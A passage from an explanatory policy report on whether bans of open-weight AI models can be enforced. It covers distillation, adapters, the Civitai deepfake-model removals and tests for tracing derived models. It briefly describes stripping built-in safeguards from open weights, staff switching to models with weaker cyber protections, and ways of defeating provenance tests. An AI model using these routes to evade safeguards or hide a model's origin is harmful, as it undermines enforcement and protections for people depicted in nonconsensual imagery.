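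No outside body has audited the 90 to 99 per cent figure, and it covers only Anthropic's own platform. Zhipu's behaviour suggests that some of the lost traffic moves to other models. When Fable's cyber safeguards frustrated its staff, they switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they judged the protections there weaker. Users of kino.to similarly moved to other sites when police closed it. To close this gap, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exchanged data on distillation attempts since April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

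Even a 99 per cent cut might leave a distiller with plenty of examples. It would reduce Moonshot's 23 million exchanges to 230,000, still 230 times as many as s1 needed. The comparison is rough, because the cut applies to tokens of reasoning and s1 was a small model far from today's frontier. But it means a provider's defences are much better at slowing a laboratory that wants to match a leading model than at stopping someone who wants to improve a small one modestly.

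### When the teacher's weights are public

Once a developer publishes a teacher's weights, distillers no longer have to go through the developer to use it. Someone who runs K3 on rented chips needs no account with Moonshot, faces no classifier and can record the full probabilities as well as the text. Suppose eight chips together produce 8,000 tokens a second and rent for $40 an hour, and each example is 20,000 tokens long. A set of 1,000 examples would take 42 minutes and cost $28. A set of 800,000 would take 23 days and cost about $22,000, which a small company could afford.

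An enforcer can try to stop a K3-sized model at the data centres that run it, but a distilled student model with 27 billion weights fits on a gaming graphics card. The first person to distil the student needs data-centre machines for a few hours or weeks, but everyone who downloads it needs only the card. This matters most to an enforcer who wants to stop ordinary use, because a group that needs the teacher's full ability still has to run the teacher.

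A ban on K3's files would not cover the student unless the law also banned models trained on K3's outputs, and an enforcer would then have to prove that a model had been trained on them. The developer may also have permitted such training. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows others to train models on R1's outputs, and s1.1 was trained that way. If a government had ordered every host to delete R1 in March 2025, s1.1 would still have worked.

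## Fine-tuned derivatives and adapters

The student model s1-32B learned from Gemini's reasoning, but it started as a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. That also makes it a derivative, a model made by altering another one. The shrunken copies of Kimi K3 are derivatives too, although their makers wanted them to behave as much like K3 as possible. Many other derivatives were made to behave differently from the original.

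### Fine-tuning, merging and adapters

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of examples. It starts from the trained weights rather than random numbers, so the model keeps most of what it has learned, and the extra training may take minutes or hours instead of months. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a new set of files as large as the base model's.

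Merging requires no training. Someone takes two models with the same layout and averages the weights in matching positions:

merged weight = *a* × weight in model A + (1 − *a*) × weight in model B

The fraction *a* sets how much each model contributes. If one developer fine-tunes a model on French and another fine-tunes the same model on medical texts, an average of the two often has some of both abilities. Averaging models from unrelated families normally produces a model that outputs nonsense, because weights in the same position have different functions.

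An adapter leaves the base model's weights alone and stores the changes in a separate file. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A neural network keeps its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and fine-tuning in effect adds a table of corrections to each one. LoRA builds the corrections by multiplying two much thinner tables:

new matrix = *W* + *B* × *A*

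If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The adapter contains only *B* and *A*, so it stores *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. Whoever trains the adapter chooses *r*, the rank.

A rank-1 adapter for a matrix with four rows and four columns stores one column, *B*, and one row, *A*. If *B* is (1, 2, 0, −1) and *A* is (0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.2), the first row of corrections is the same as *A*, the second is twice *A*, the third is all zeros and the fourth is *A* with its signs reversed. Eight stored numbers produce 16 corrections, but every row has to be a multiple of *A*. A higher rank loosens that restriction. A fairly low rank is often enough, because the changes a new task requires are much simpler than the model itself.

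The saving grows with the size of the matrix. Meta's smallest LLaMA model has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. The adapters in the table correct all 128 of those matrices and store each number at 16 bits.

| Rank | Numbers stored per matrix | Share of the full matrix | Size of the adapter | Download at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.2% | 8 MB | 0.7 seconds |
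| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% | 34 MB | 3 seconds |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 134 MB | 11 seconds |
| No adapter (the whole base model) | 16,777,216 | 100% | 13 GB | 17 minutes |

An adapter of rank 16 is about the size of an album of compressed songs and just as easy to share. But unlike a song, which plays on any phone, an adapter is a set of changes to one particular model and does nothing without it. The user has to load the base model as well, or merge the two into a new file as large as the base model.

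This dependence matters most for very large models. A gaming card is enough to adapt a small model. Anyone could download an adapter for K3 in seconds, but making or using one requires data-centre chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect harmful fine-tuning of the largest models to remain mostly the work of well-resourced groups for this reason.

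### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had more than 300,000 model pages in August 2023 (*Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023) and 555,755 in March 2024 (*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, 2024). By the summer of 2025 there were 1.86 million, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the public record of every one for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). An uploader can name the model that a new one came from and label the new one as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The researchers used these labels to draw family trees.

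IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and the family tree stopped at five generations. Most trees are similarly wide and shallow, but a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. FLUX.1-dev, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, had the most direct descendants. Alibaba made the largest claim for any family, saying in early 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, though that total covers dozens of base models of different sizes.

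Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of models and their derivatives and found that the licence had changed in 15 per cent of them, or about 48,000 pairs. Most changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. Uploaders cannot normally cancel Google's terms by choosing another licence, but someone who downloads the model three generations later may see only the new one.

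Documentation also tends to get shorter as models are adapted. A third of all the models had no model card, the page where a developer explains what a model is and how to use it. Models with recorded relatives nearly always had one, but a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

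These figures cover only relationships that uploaders chose to record. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it out, and an enforcer would then have to test the model itself. So Laufer and colleagues probably undercount derivatives, especially the ones an enforcer would be looking for.

### Civitai and the models of real people

The best-documented attempt to suppress derivatives took place on Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 231,252 models there in January 2025, all but 9,948 of them adapters. About 15 per cent of the adapters, roughly 33,000, imitated a real person. People used many of these to make nonconsensual sexual images of women.

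Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment processors. The next day, new entries surged on an archive site that lists models and links to copies of them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 image models made for purposes that the main hosts prohibit or restrict, and the largest monthly jump in its data came in April 2025. The archive accounted for 62 per cent of that month's new entries, and 79 per cent of the archive's entries for the month appeared on 24 April. A surge on a single day looks more like a bulk import by the archive's operators than the mass migration of models from Civitai that *Monet* describes. *Monet* also suggests that the new rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish, but the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, at 451 in April and 446 in May.

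The new rules did not satisfy the processors. In May 2025 Civitai announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, according to *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, by the technology news site 404 Media. On 22 May, Civitai banned all models and images based on real people, including harmless ones (*Policy Update*, 2025). It said it needed the ban to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

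Civitai's users had expected something like this and started organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, so they may have made many of the copies before Civitai deleted anything. Eight weeks later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* compared Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models with the volunteers' index. Civitai had removed at least 50,000 models, and more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" that revealed nothing about their purpose. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, but the volunteers ran a website that matched each deleted model to its new address.

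Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules forbade sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models that imitate real people. More than a week later the models were still online, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from the AI publication Transformer. Transformer sent the company a list of addresses, and by 24 July it had removed only some of those models and had not banned the few accounts that had uploaded most of the models. A spokesperson asked people to report anything that broke the rules. The company still faced similar criticism a year later. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises tests by the group AI Forensics, in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without testers having to bypass any safeguard.

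Later measurements show that many deleted models are still available. By the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues had found 8,318 of the models they studied on the archive site, and 997 of these, or 12 per cent, had disappeared from Civitai. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed the links that users of a 4chan board posted in early 2026. Nearly all the sexual models they shared came through one archive, and 63 per cent of those had been deleted at their original host at least once. The percentages differ so much partly because the archive also lists models that never disappeared, while forum users have a particular reason to use it for models they can't get elsewhere. Neither figure measures the share of deleted models that survived. The only evidence on that is 404 Media's figure of 5,000 out of 50,000, which is a minimum.

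The rescue needed little storage because adapters are small. If each file is about 100 MB, all 50,000 would take up 5 TB, little more than three copies of K3. One volunteer with a few hard drives could keep the whole collection.

But any host that wanted to act against the archive could have done so easily. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Civitai had published a digital fingerprint for every model, and the list that 404 Media used included these fingerprints. Hugging Face could have searched its own storage for them. Its slow response therefore reflects its willingness to act more than any technical limit.

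The ban probably still made a difference for casual users, since it closed the main catalogue and its search page. It did much less to stop people who knew about the archive or could train a replacement. Cui and colleagues also found that newer open models can produce this kind of image from a single photograph, without an adapter for the person shown. Some users never need the files, because companies generate images for them on request. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the models in their study to entries offered by two such companies, one of which offered all but two of the models. Such a service can keep one base model in memory and swap in a small adapter for each customer, so offering thousands of adapters costs little more than offering one. Like Civitai, it is also a registered business that needs card payments.

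### What a ban on a base model covers

Pirated films and programs also come in altered versions. A cracked program opens without checking the licence, and a re-encoded film is smaller or has subtitles in another language. But people want these versions because they do the same thing as the original, so a court that bans the original can easily ban them too. The closest older equivalent of an adapter is a mod, an add-on that gives a computer game new maps or rules and usually needs the original game to run. Counter-Strike began in 1999 as a free mod for Half-Life and became one of the most popular online games in the world.

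A derivative can likewise do something new and lawful. Tse and colleagues give the examples of models fine-tuned for languages with little written material, for a particular region, or for specialised professional work. Zhipu, which publishes open weights and so has an interest in stressing their benefits, helped write that document, but these uses are common. Derivatives can also be more dangerous than the original. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can remove the safeguards built into open weights.

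In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras asked how an American ban on Chinese open models would apply to a model that a US start-up had improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. Schnapper-Casteras, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, opposes such a ban, but its supporters would have to answer the same question.

A ban that named only the original files would be almost useless, because anyone could escape it by quantizing the model. Extending the ban to every file that contains the base model's weights in altered form would close most of this loophole, but it might still miss adapters, which contain only changes to those weights. That gap hardly matters if the enforcer has removed the base model, since an adapter doesn't work without it. But if copies of the base model remain, people will go on sharing adapters, which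 are much easier to transfer than full models.

A ban on everything descended from the base model would cover the adapters, but it would also cover a hospital's model for summarising patient notes. If that model is a fourth-generation derivative with an Apache licence and an automatically generated description, and nobody recorded its parent, the hospital's lawyers would have no easy way to tell that it was illegal. A wide ban could therefore deter careful organisations from using small open models in general.

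In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A ban could use the same threshold, but nearly every derivative would then count as the banned model, because almost no fine-tuning comes near it. Training s1, for example, took a tiny fraction of the computing power that Alibaba had used to train the base model. The Commission, however, was deciding who has to keep records and publish documentation, where a mistake does much less harm than it would under a criminal law.

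A government could instead ban derivatives according to what they do, as Civitai did when it removed models of real people but left general-purpose base models alone. This protects lawful derivatives, but anyone can still remake the banned ones from the same base. Somebody would also have to examine each derivative. MacCarthy's proposed safety assessment might be practical for a few dozen leading models a year, but it could not keep up with a site that added more than a million in under two years.

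## Recognising a banned model after it has been altered

A ban that covers a model's derivatives works only if someone can identify a derivative even when its uploader has not named the original model. Websites that host films and photographs have dealt with altered copies for years, but their best tool for doing so does not work on weights.

### How hosts find pirated films and illegal images

The simplest tool is an exact hash, the kind of digital fingerprint that Civitai published for each of its models. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short, 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A host can keep a list of banned files' hashes and check each upload against it almost instantly.

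Cryptographic hash functions are designed so that changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, in no predictable pattern. If someone trims a second from a film or saves a photograph again at lower quality, the new hash looks nothing like the old one.

Perceptual matching gets round this by describing what a picture or recording looks or sounds like. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. It converts a picture to black and white, resizes it to a standard format, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting list of numbers hardly changes when someone recompresses or slightly recolours the picture, so a host looks for lists close to a known one. YouTube's Content ID, which dates from 2007, does something similar with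 sound and video that copyright owners supply.

Pirates evade Content ID by, for example, mirroring the picture or speeding up the sound, but they can't alter a video so much that viewers no longer want to watch it.

People don't look at or listen to weights as they do films and music, so an altered model only has to keep working, and it can still work after almost every number in the file has changed. Quantization rewrites all the weights it is applied to, and full fine-tuning shifts nearly all of a model's weights slightly. Merging an adapter changes only the matrices it applies to, so a host that hashed each matrix separately could still match the others. That would catch careless uploaders, but anyone could defeat it by rounding all the weights.

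### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a short way from where they started. Two models that developers train separately start from different random numbers, and their weights end up unrelated. One test therefore lines up the weights of the suspect model, *a*, with those of the banned model, *b*, and computes their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ ÷ √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²)

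Identical weights score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The eight weights in the earlier quantization example score 0.999 against their 4-bit copies and 0.955 against their 2-bit copies, even though quantization changed most of the numbers.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that saves time by reading only 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion weights, instead of the full 15 GB or so. It samples the same positions in every model, so it can compare any two models of the same shape weight by weight. It scored a 4-bit copy of Mistral's first 7-billion-weight model at 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three others to estimate the probability that two models are related, and reports them as related only if that probability is at least 90 per cent.

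Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parents the developers had documented, including fine-tunes, models with long further training and one merge. It picked the right parent all 13 times and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong family. They left out comparisons with the parent's close siblings, such as a later version of the same Mistral model, because those models really are related. The test does not show how often the tool would confuse a banned model with a permitted sibling.

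The same samples can show how much of a banned model went into a merge. If a merge mixes models A and B in proportions *a* and 1 − *a*, then merged weight − B = *a* × (A − B) at every position, which gives half a million equations with one unknown. For a three-model merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Such estimates could matter to a court deciding whether a merge contains enough of a banned model to fall under the ban. But the tool needs a list of possible parents, and if the real parent is missing, it may spread the shares among more distant ancestors.

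Someone can hide a model's origin from the direct comparison without any training. The units in a layer have no natural order, so a short program can shuffle them, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The model gives the same answers as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Adding or removing layers can also defeat the comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The comparison also can't be made when someone shares an adapter on its own.

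### Statistical patterns and the Pangu dispute

Shuffling the numbers in a matrix does not change how widely they are spread. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) used this to build a fingerprint in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, layer by layer, which gives a curve for each of the four types of attention matrix. They then rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between those of two models. A correlation of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape.

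On 4 July 2025 the group, which called itself HonestAGI, posted a paper on GitHub that used the method to claim that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June. The correlations between the two models for the four types of matrix ran from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. According to TMTPost (2025), HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

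Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), it said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said its team had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice, because a developer can reuse Alibaba's published code without using its weights.

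The correlation is harder to explain away, and Yoon and colleagues supported it with some good comparisons. Alibaba had made an earlier model, Qwen1.5-MoE, from a smaller ordinary model by the kind of conversion they accused Huawei of, and its curves still resembled the smaller model's. But 12 models are a small sample for deciding how unusual 0.927 is, and pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, which Yoon and colleagues could explain only by guessing that Huawei had replaced the tokenizer. They also presented the case as proof that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reported, but that follows only if Huawei did start from Qwen.

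The later study *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared more than 110 pairs of models. On the HonestAGI measure, scores for pairs with independent origins overlapped with scores for pairs from the same series, such as the small and large versions of one company's model. Chen and colleagues' own measure, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix, separated these groups better. When weights average close to zero, this is nearly equivalent to the standard deviation, so most of the improvement probably comes from adding the feed-forward matrices, the other large part of each layer. HonestAGI had also compared those matrices, and found that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B matched closely.

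HonestAGI's GitHub page later disappeared, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party settled the argument. The evidence was enough for an embarrassing news story, but a criminal court would require far more. Bin Adil and Aamir's own tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's, and shows the scores of unrelated models alongside the result.

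### Watching the layers at work

Another approach is to run the model and record what happens inside it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TrFP, which gives the model 200 texts and records its internal state, a long list of numbers, after every layer. For each layer, it calculates how much that layer changed the state, how this change compares with the one made by the layer before, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. All of these are distances, so shuffling the model's units does not affect them. Two models count as related under this test if their sets of distances have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

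Tang and colleagues compared TrFP with five other methods on 56 models from seven families, counting two sizes of Qwen2.5 as unrelated families. The table shows how often each method recognised the 98 related pairs and how often it wrongly flagged the 672 unrelated ones. Direct weight comparison could not read one type of 4-bit file, so its results cover slightly fewer pairs.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs flagged |
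|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling leaves unchanged | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal states at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired texts | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

The three methods in the middle did poorly for two reasons. Separately trained models learn similar internal descriptions of the same texts, so similarity alone does not prove that one model was derived from the other. The usual formula for measuring that similarity also gives scores that are too high when there are few texts and many numbers per text. When Tang and colleagues used it to compare two sets of random numbers, the score was 0.976 out of 1. A corrected formula gave 0.001.

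The comparison probably favours TrFP, however, because all six methods had to use the same cut-off of 0.5. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average of 0.988 and unrelated ones 0.751, so a higher cut-off would have removed many of its false alarms. No cut-off would have sorted all of REEF's pairs correctly, because it scored one small Qwen model as closer to an unrelated model than to its own chat version.

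The next table shows similarity scores after heavier alterations. The original model is Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights in the first four rows and Qwen2.5-7B in the last.

| Alteration | PCS | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens of financial text | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Further training on 13 billion tokens, mainly for Chinese | 0.928 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| Further training on 500 billion tokens, for code | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.999 |
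| Pruning to 1.3 billion weights | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.884 |
| Shuffling the units | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

TrFP's score also averaged 0.88 for 4-bit copies and 0.81 between a merged model and each of its three parents. Tang and colleagues then attacked their own method by fine-tuning models to lower the score. The attack worked almost perfectly on the texts the attacker used, but the score stayed above 0.5 on a private set of texts. An enforcer would therefore have to keep the texts secret, and would have trouble defending a secret test in open court. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights, and running TrFP on Kimi K3 would take a rack of data-centre chips.

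### Comparing answers without the weights

Sometimes an enforcer can only send questions to a model, for example when a company offers it as a paid service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends the suspect model and the possible parent the same random fragments of text, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often both models produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with a set of control models known not to be the parent. The test finds a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

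Suppose the suspect model agrees with the banned model on 50 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45 per cent. If the banned model were no closer than the control, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 20,000 tries, so the test would find a match. With 500 prompts, the same gap would appear about once in 17 tries, too often for the test to find a match. The test also requires stronger evidence as the number of controls grows, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false match.

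Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of its matches were correct. Choosing prompts on which the known models tended to disagree cut the number needed to about 500. When the researchers named one suspected parent, as an enforcer would, nearly all the matches were correct. But about 72 per cent of the models in their larger collection were derivatives, whereas nearly all models on a public hub would be unrelated to the banned one, so a larger share of matches there could be wrong.

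The test's accuracy depends heavily on the control models. With only four controls, chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the matches were correct. Two medical models by different developers may give similar answers because they do the same job, and general-purpose controls would make one look like a descendant of the other. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, but a service could try to do so by adding instructions to every request or altering some of the answers.

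Quantized copies should be easy to recognise this way. Unsloth's 594 GB copy of K3 chose the same next token as the original 79 per cent of the time, whereas the two most similar pretrained models in Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection agreed only 64 per cent of the time. The figures come from different kinds of text, so the comparison is rough.

A merged model can have several parents, but the researchers' test identifies only the closest one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely parents. The user chooses in advance the level of confidence that the set includes all of them.

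### Marks that the developer adds

A developer can also mark a model before publishing it, usually by training it to give a particular reply to a secret phrase that no ordinary user would type. If a suspect model gives that reply, it almost certainly came from the marked one. Mapmakers used to add invented streets so that they could recognise copies of their maps.

Many such marks do not last. In *KinGuard* (2026), two rounds of light fine-tuning completely erased a mark called Chain&Hash and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable. Merging the marked model with a maths model quickly removed both. The paper's own mark relies on knowledge taught to the model instead of a fixed reply, and it survived four ways of merging with a success rate near 100 per cent. The mark in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) stayed effective after quantization, and most models kept it after fine-tuning on general instructions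 or medical conversations. The inventors tested their own marks in both cases, and neither test shows what happens when someone who knows how the mark works tries to remove it.

An enforcer can use a mark only if the developer added one and reveals the secret needed to detect it. Moonshot has no reason to help an American agency find copies of K3. Marks are more useful when someone steals a company's closed model, because the company wants to prove where the copy came from.

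Some developers mark a model's output instead, by making the model slightly favour certain words so that a statistical check can recognise its text. Tse and colleagues point out that people who hold the weights can remove this mark by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights or changing how they run it.

### Students of a banned model

Weight tests cannot detect distillation. They would trace s1-32B to Qwen2.5, its starting point, and find no sign of Gemini, its teacher. Tang and colleagues included some "distilled" models among their 56, but counted each as a relative of the model family it belonged to. TrFP's perfect score on those models probably shows that it recognised the student's starting point.

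Comparing answers might work better, since a student learns to write like its teacher, but Nikolić and colleagues did not test this. The teacher's hidden mark probably would not reach the student either, because a distiller rarely has a reason to ask the teacher about a secret phrase. An enforcer would have to prove distillation mostly with other evidence, such as the account records that Anthropic collected.

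### Screening a hub of 2.9 million models

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model pages in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Suppose 1,000 of them are derivatives of a banned model, and a test detects 95 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else:

correct flags = 1,000 × 95% = 950

wrong flags = 2,899,000 × 0.1% = 2,899

The host would miss 50 derivatives, and only a quarter of its flags would be correct. Even a very accurate test produces mostly wrong flags when its target is so rare, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

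| False-alarm rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28,990 | 950 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2,899 | 950 | 25% |
| 0.01% | 290 | 950 | 77% |
| 0.001% | 29 | 950 | 97% |

Nobody has shown that any of these tests has a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 per cent. When a test makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). TrFP made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, so its true rate could be as high as 0.45 per cent, which would mean about 13,000 wrong flags. modelDNA made none in 107 comparisons, so its rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent, or about 81,000 wrong flags. Each study reused a few models across many pairs, so the real uncertainty is larger. To establish a rate below 0.1 per cent, researchers would need at least 3,000 independent comparisons without an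 error.

A host could run a second test on the models that the first one flagged. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 900 correct flags and three wrong ones would remain. But the errors probably overlap, because both tests could easily flag a permitted sibling of the banned model by mistake.

A modest number of machines could handle the computing. modelDNA takes about two minutes per model over an ordinary connection, so one machine would need 11 years to check all of Hugging Face, and 100 machines about 40 days. The site grew by roughly a million models between the summer of 2025 and July 2026, or about 2,800 a day, which four machines could keep up with. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they would wrongly flag about three models a day, which a small team could check by hand. Reviewing the flags from the initial search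 would be harder, since one reviewer spending an hour on each of the 3,849 would need about two years.

Any such search would also miss encrypted archives, which the host cannot read.

### Where each test can run

A public host can use all of these methods because it has the files and can run the models. It would probably hash every upload, sample the weights of those without a match, and run the compute-heavy tests only on suspicious cases.

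A cloud company is in a weaker position because, to compare weights or record internal states, it would have to start inspecting its customers' files or the programs they are running. It can question a model that a customer offers to the public, but so can a government agency with an ordinary account. Neither can question a model that a customer runs only for its own staff.

Outsiders cannot test a copy on a private disk, because its owner does not upload the file or let strangers query the model. If the police seize the disk for some other reason, however, they can run every test on it. False alarms would then matter much less, because the police would be testing a few files that they already had reason to suspect.

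## Obsolescence: how fast a banned model loses its value

People lose interest in a banned model as better ones come out, because a new model can often do the same jobs. In contrast, people still watch films from decades ago, because new films do not replace them. Even if an enforcer cannot reach copies on private disks, it may still gain by slowing the model's spread until fewer people want it. The gain depends on how quickly better models arrive and what people wanted the old one for.

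### How far open models trail the closed frontier

Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate the scores together with the difficulty of the benchmarks, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

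In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many months the best open models had lagged behind the best models overall in reaching each level of ability. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but the largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

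For 2026, Epoch AI used a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with the leading model if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those estimates. That rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

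Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter rule. But the two models' margins of error overlap heavily, so they probably count as level under the generous rule, which would make the lag shorter.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened, since Epoch changed its method and four months lies well inside the earlier interval. Epoch says its figure for 2026 may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

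In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page still showed May's figure as its latest for general ability, but it had newer results for cyber skills and for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, as well as longer exercises on simulated networks.

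| Ability tested | Open model | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | Best at each level | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| General (Epoch AI) | Best on each day | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| General (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4.3 months |
| Long cyber exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 7 months |
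| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best available | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open models from Zhipu. Lags for general ability are shorter than most lags for specialised or long tasks. yaroslavvb's figure is also low because it measures the gap on the day an open model comes out, whereas Epoch's daily average includes the weeks after the leading open model's release. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up on its cyber tests.

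The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on how it is defined. An open model's score usually falls between the scores of two closed ones, and matching it to the weaker one gives a longer lag than matching it to the stronger. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores of open and closed models, though this can hide a sudden change in the trend.

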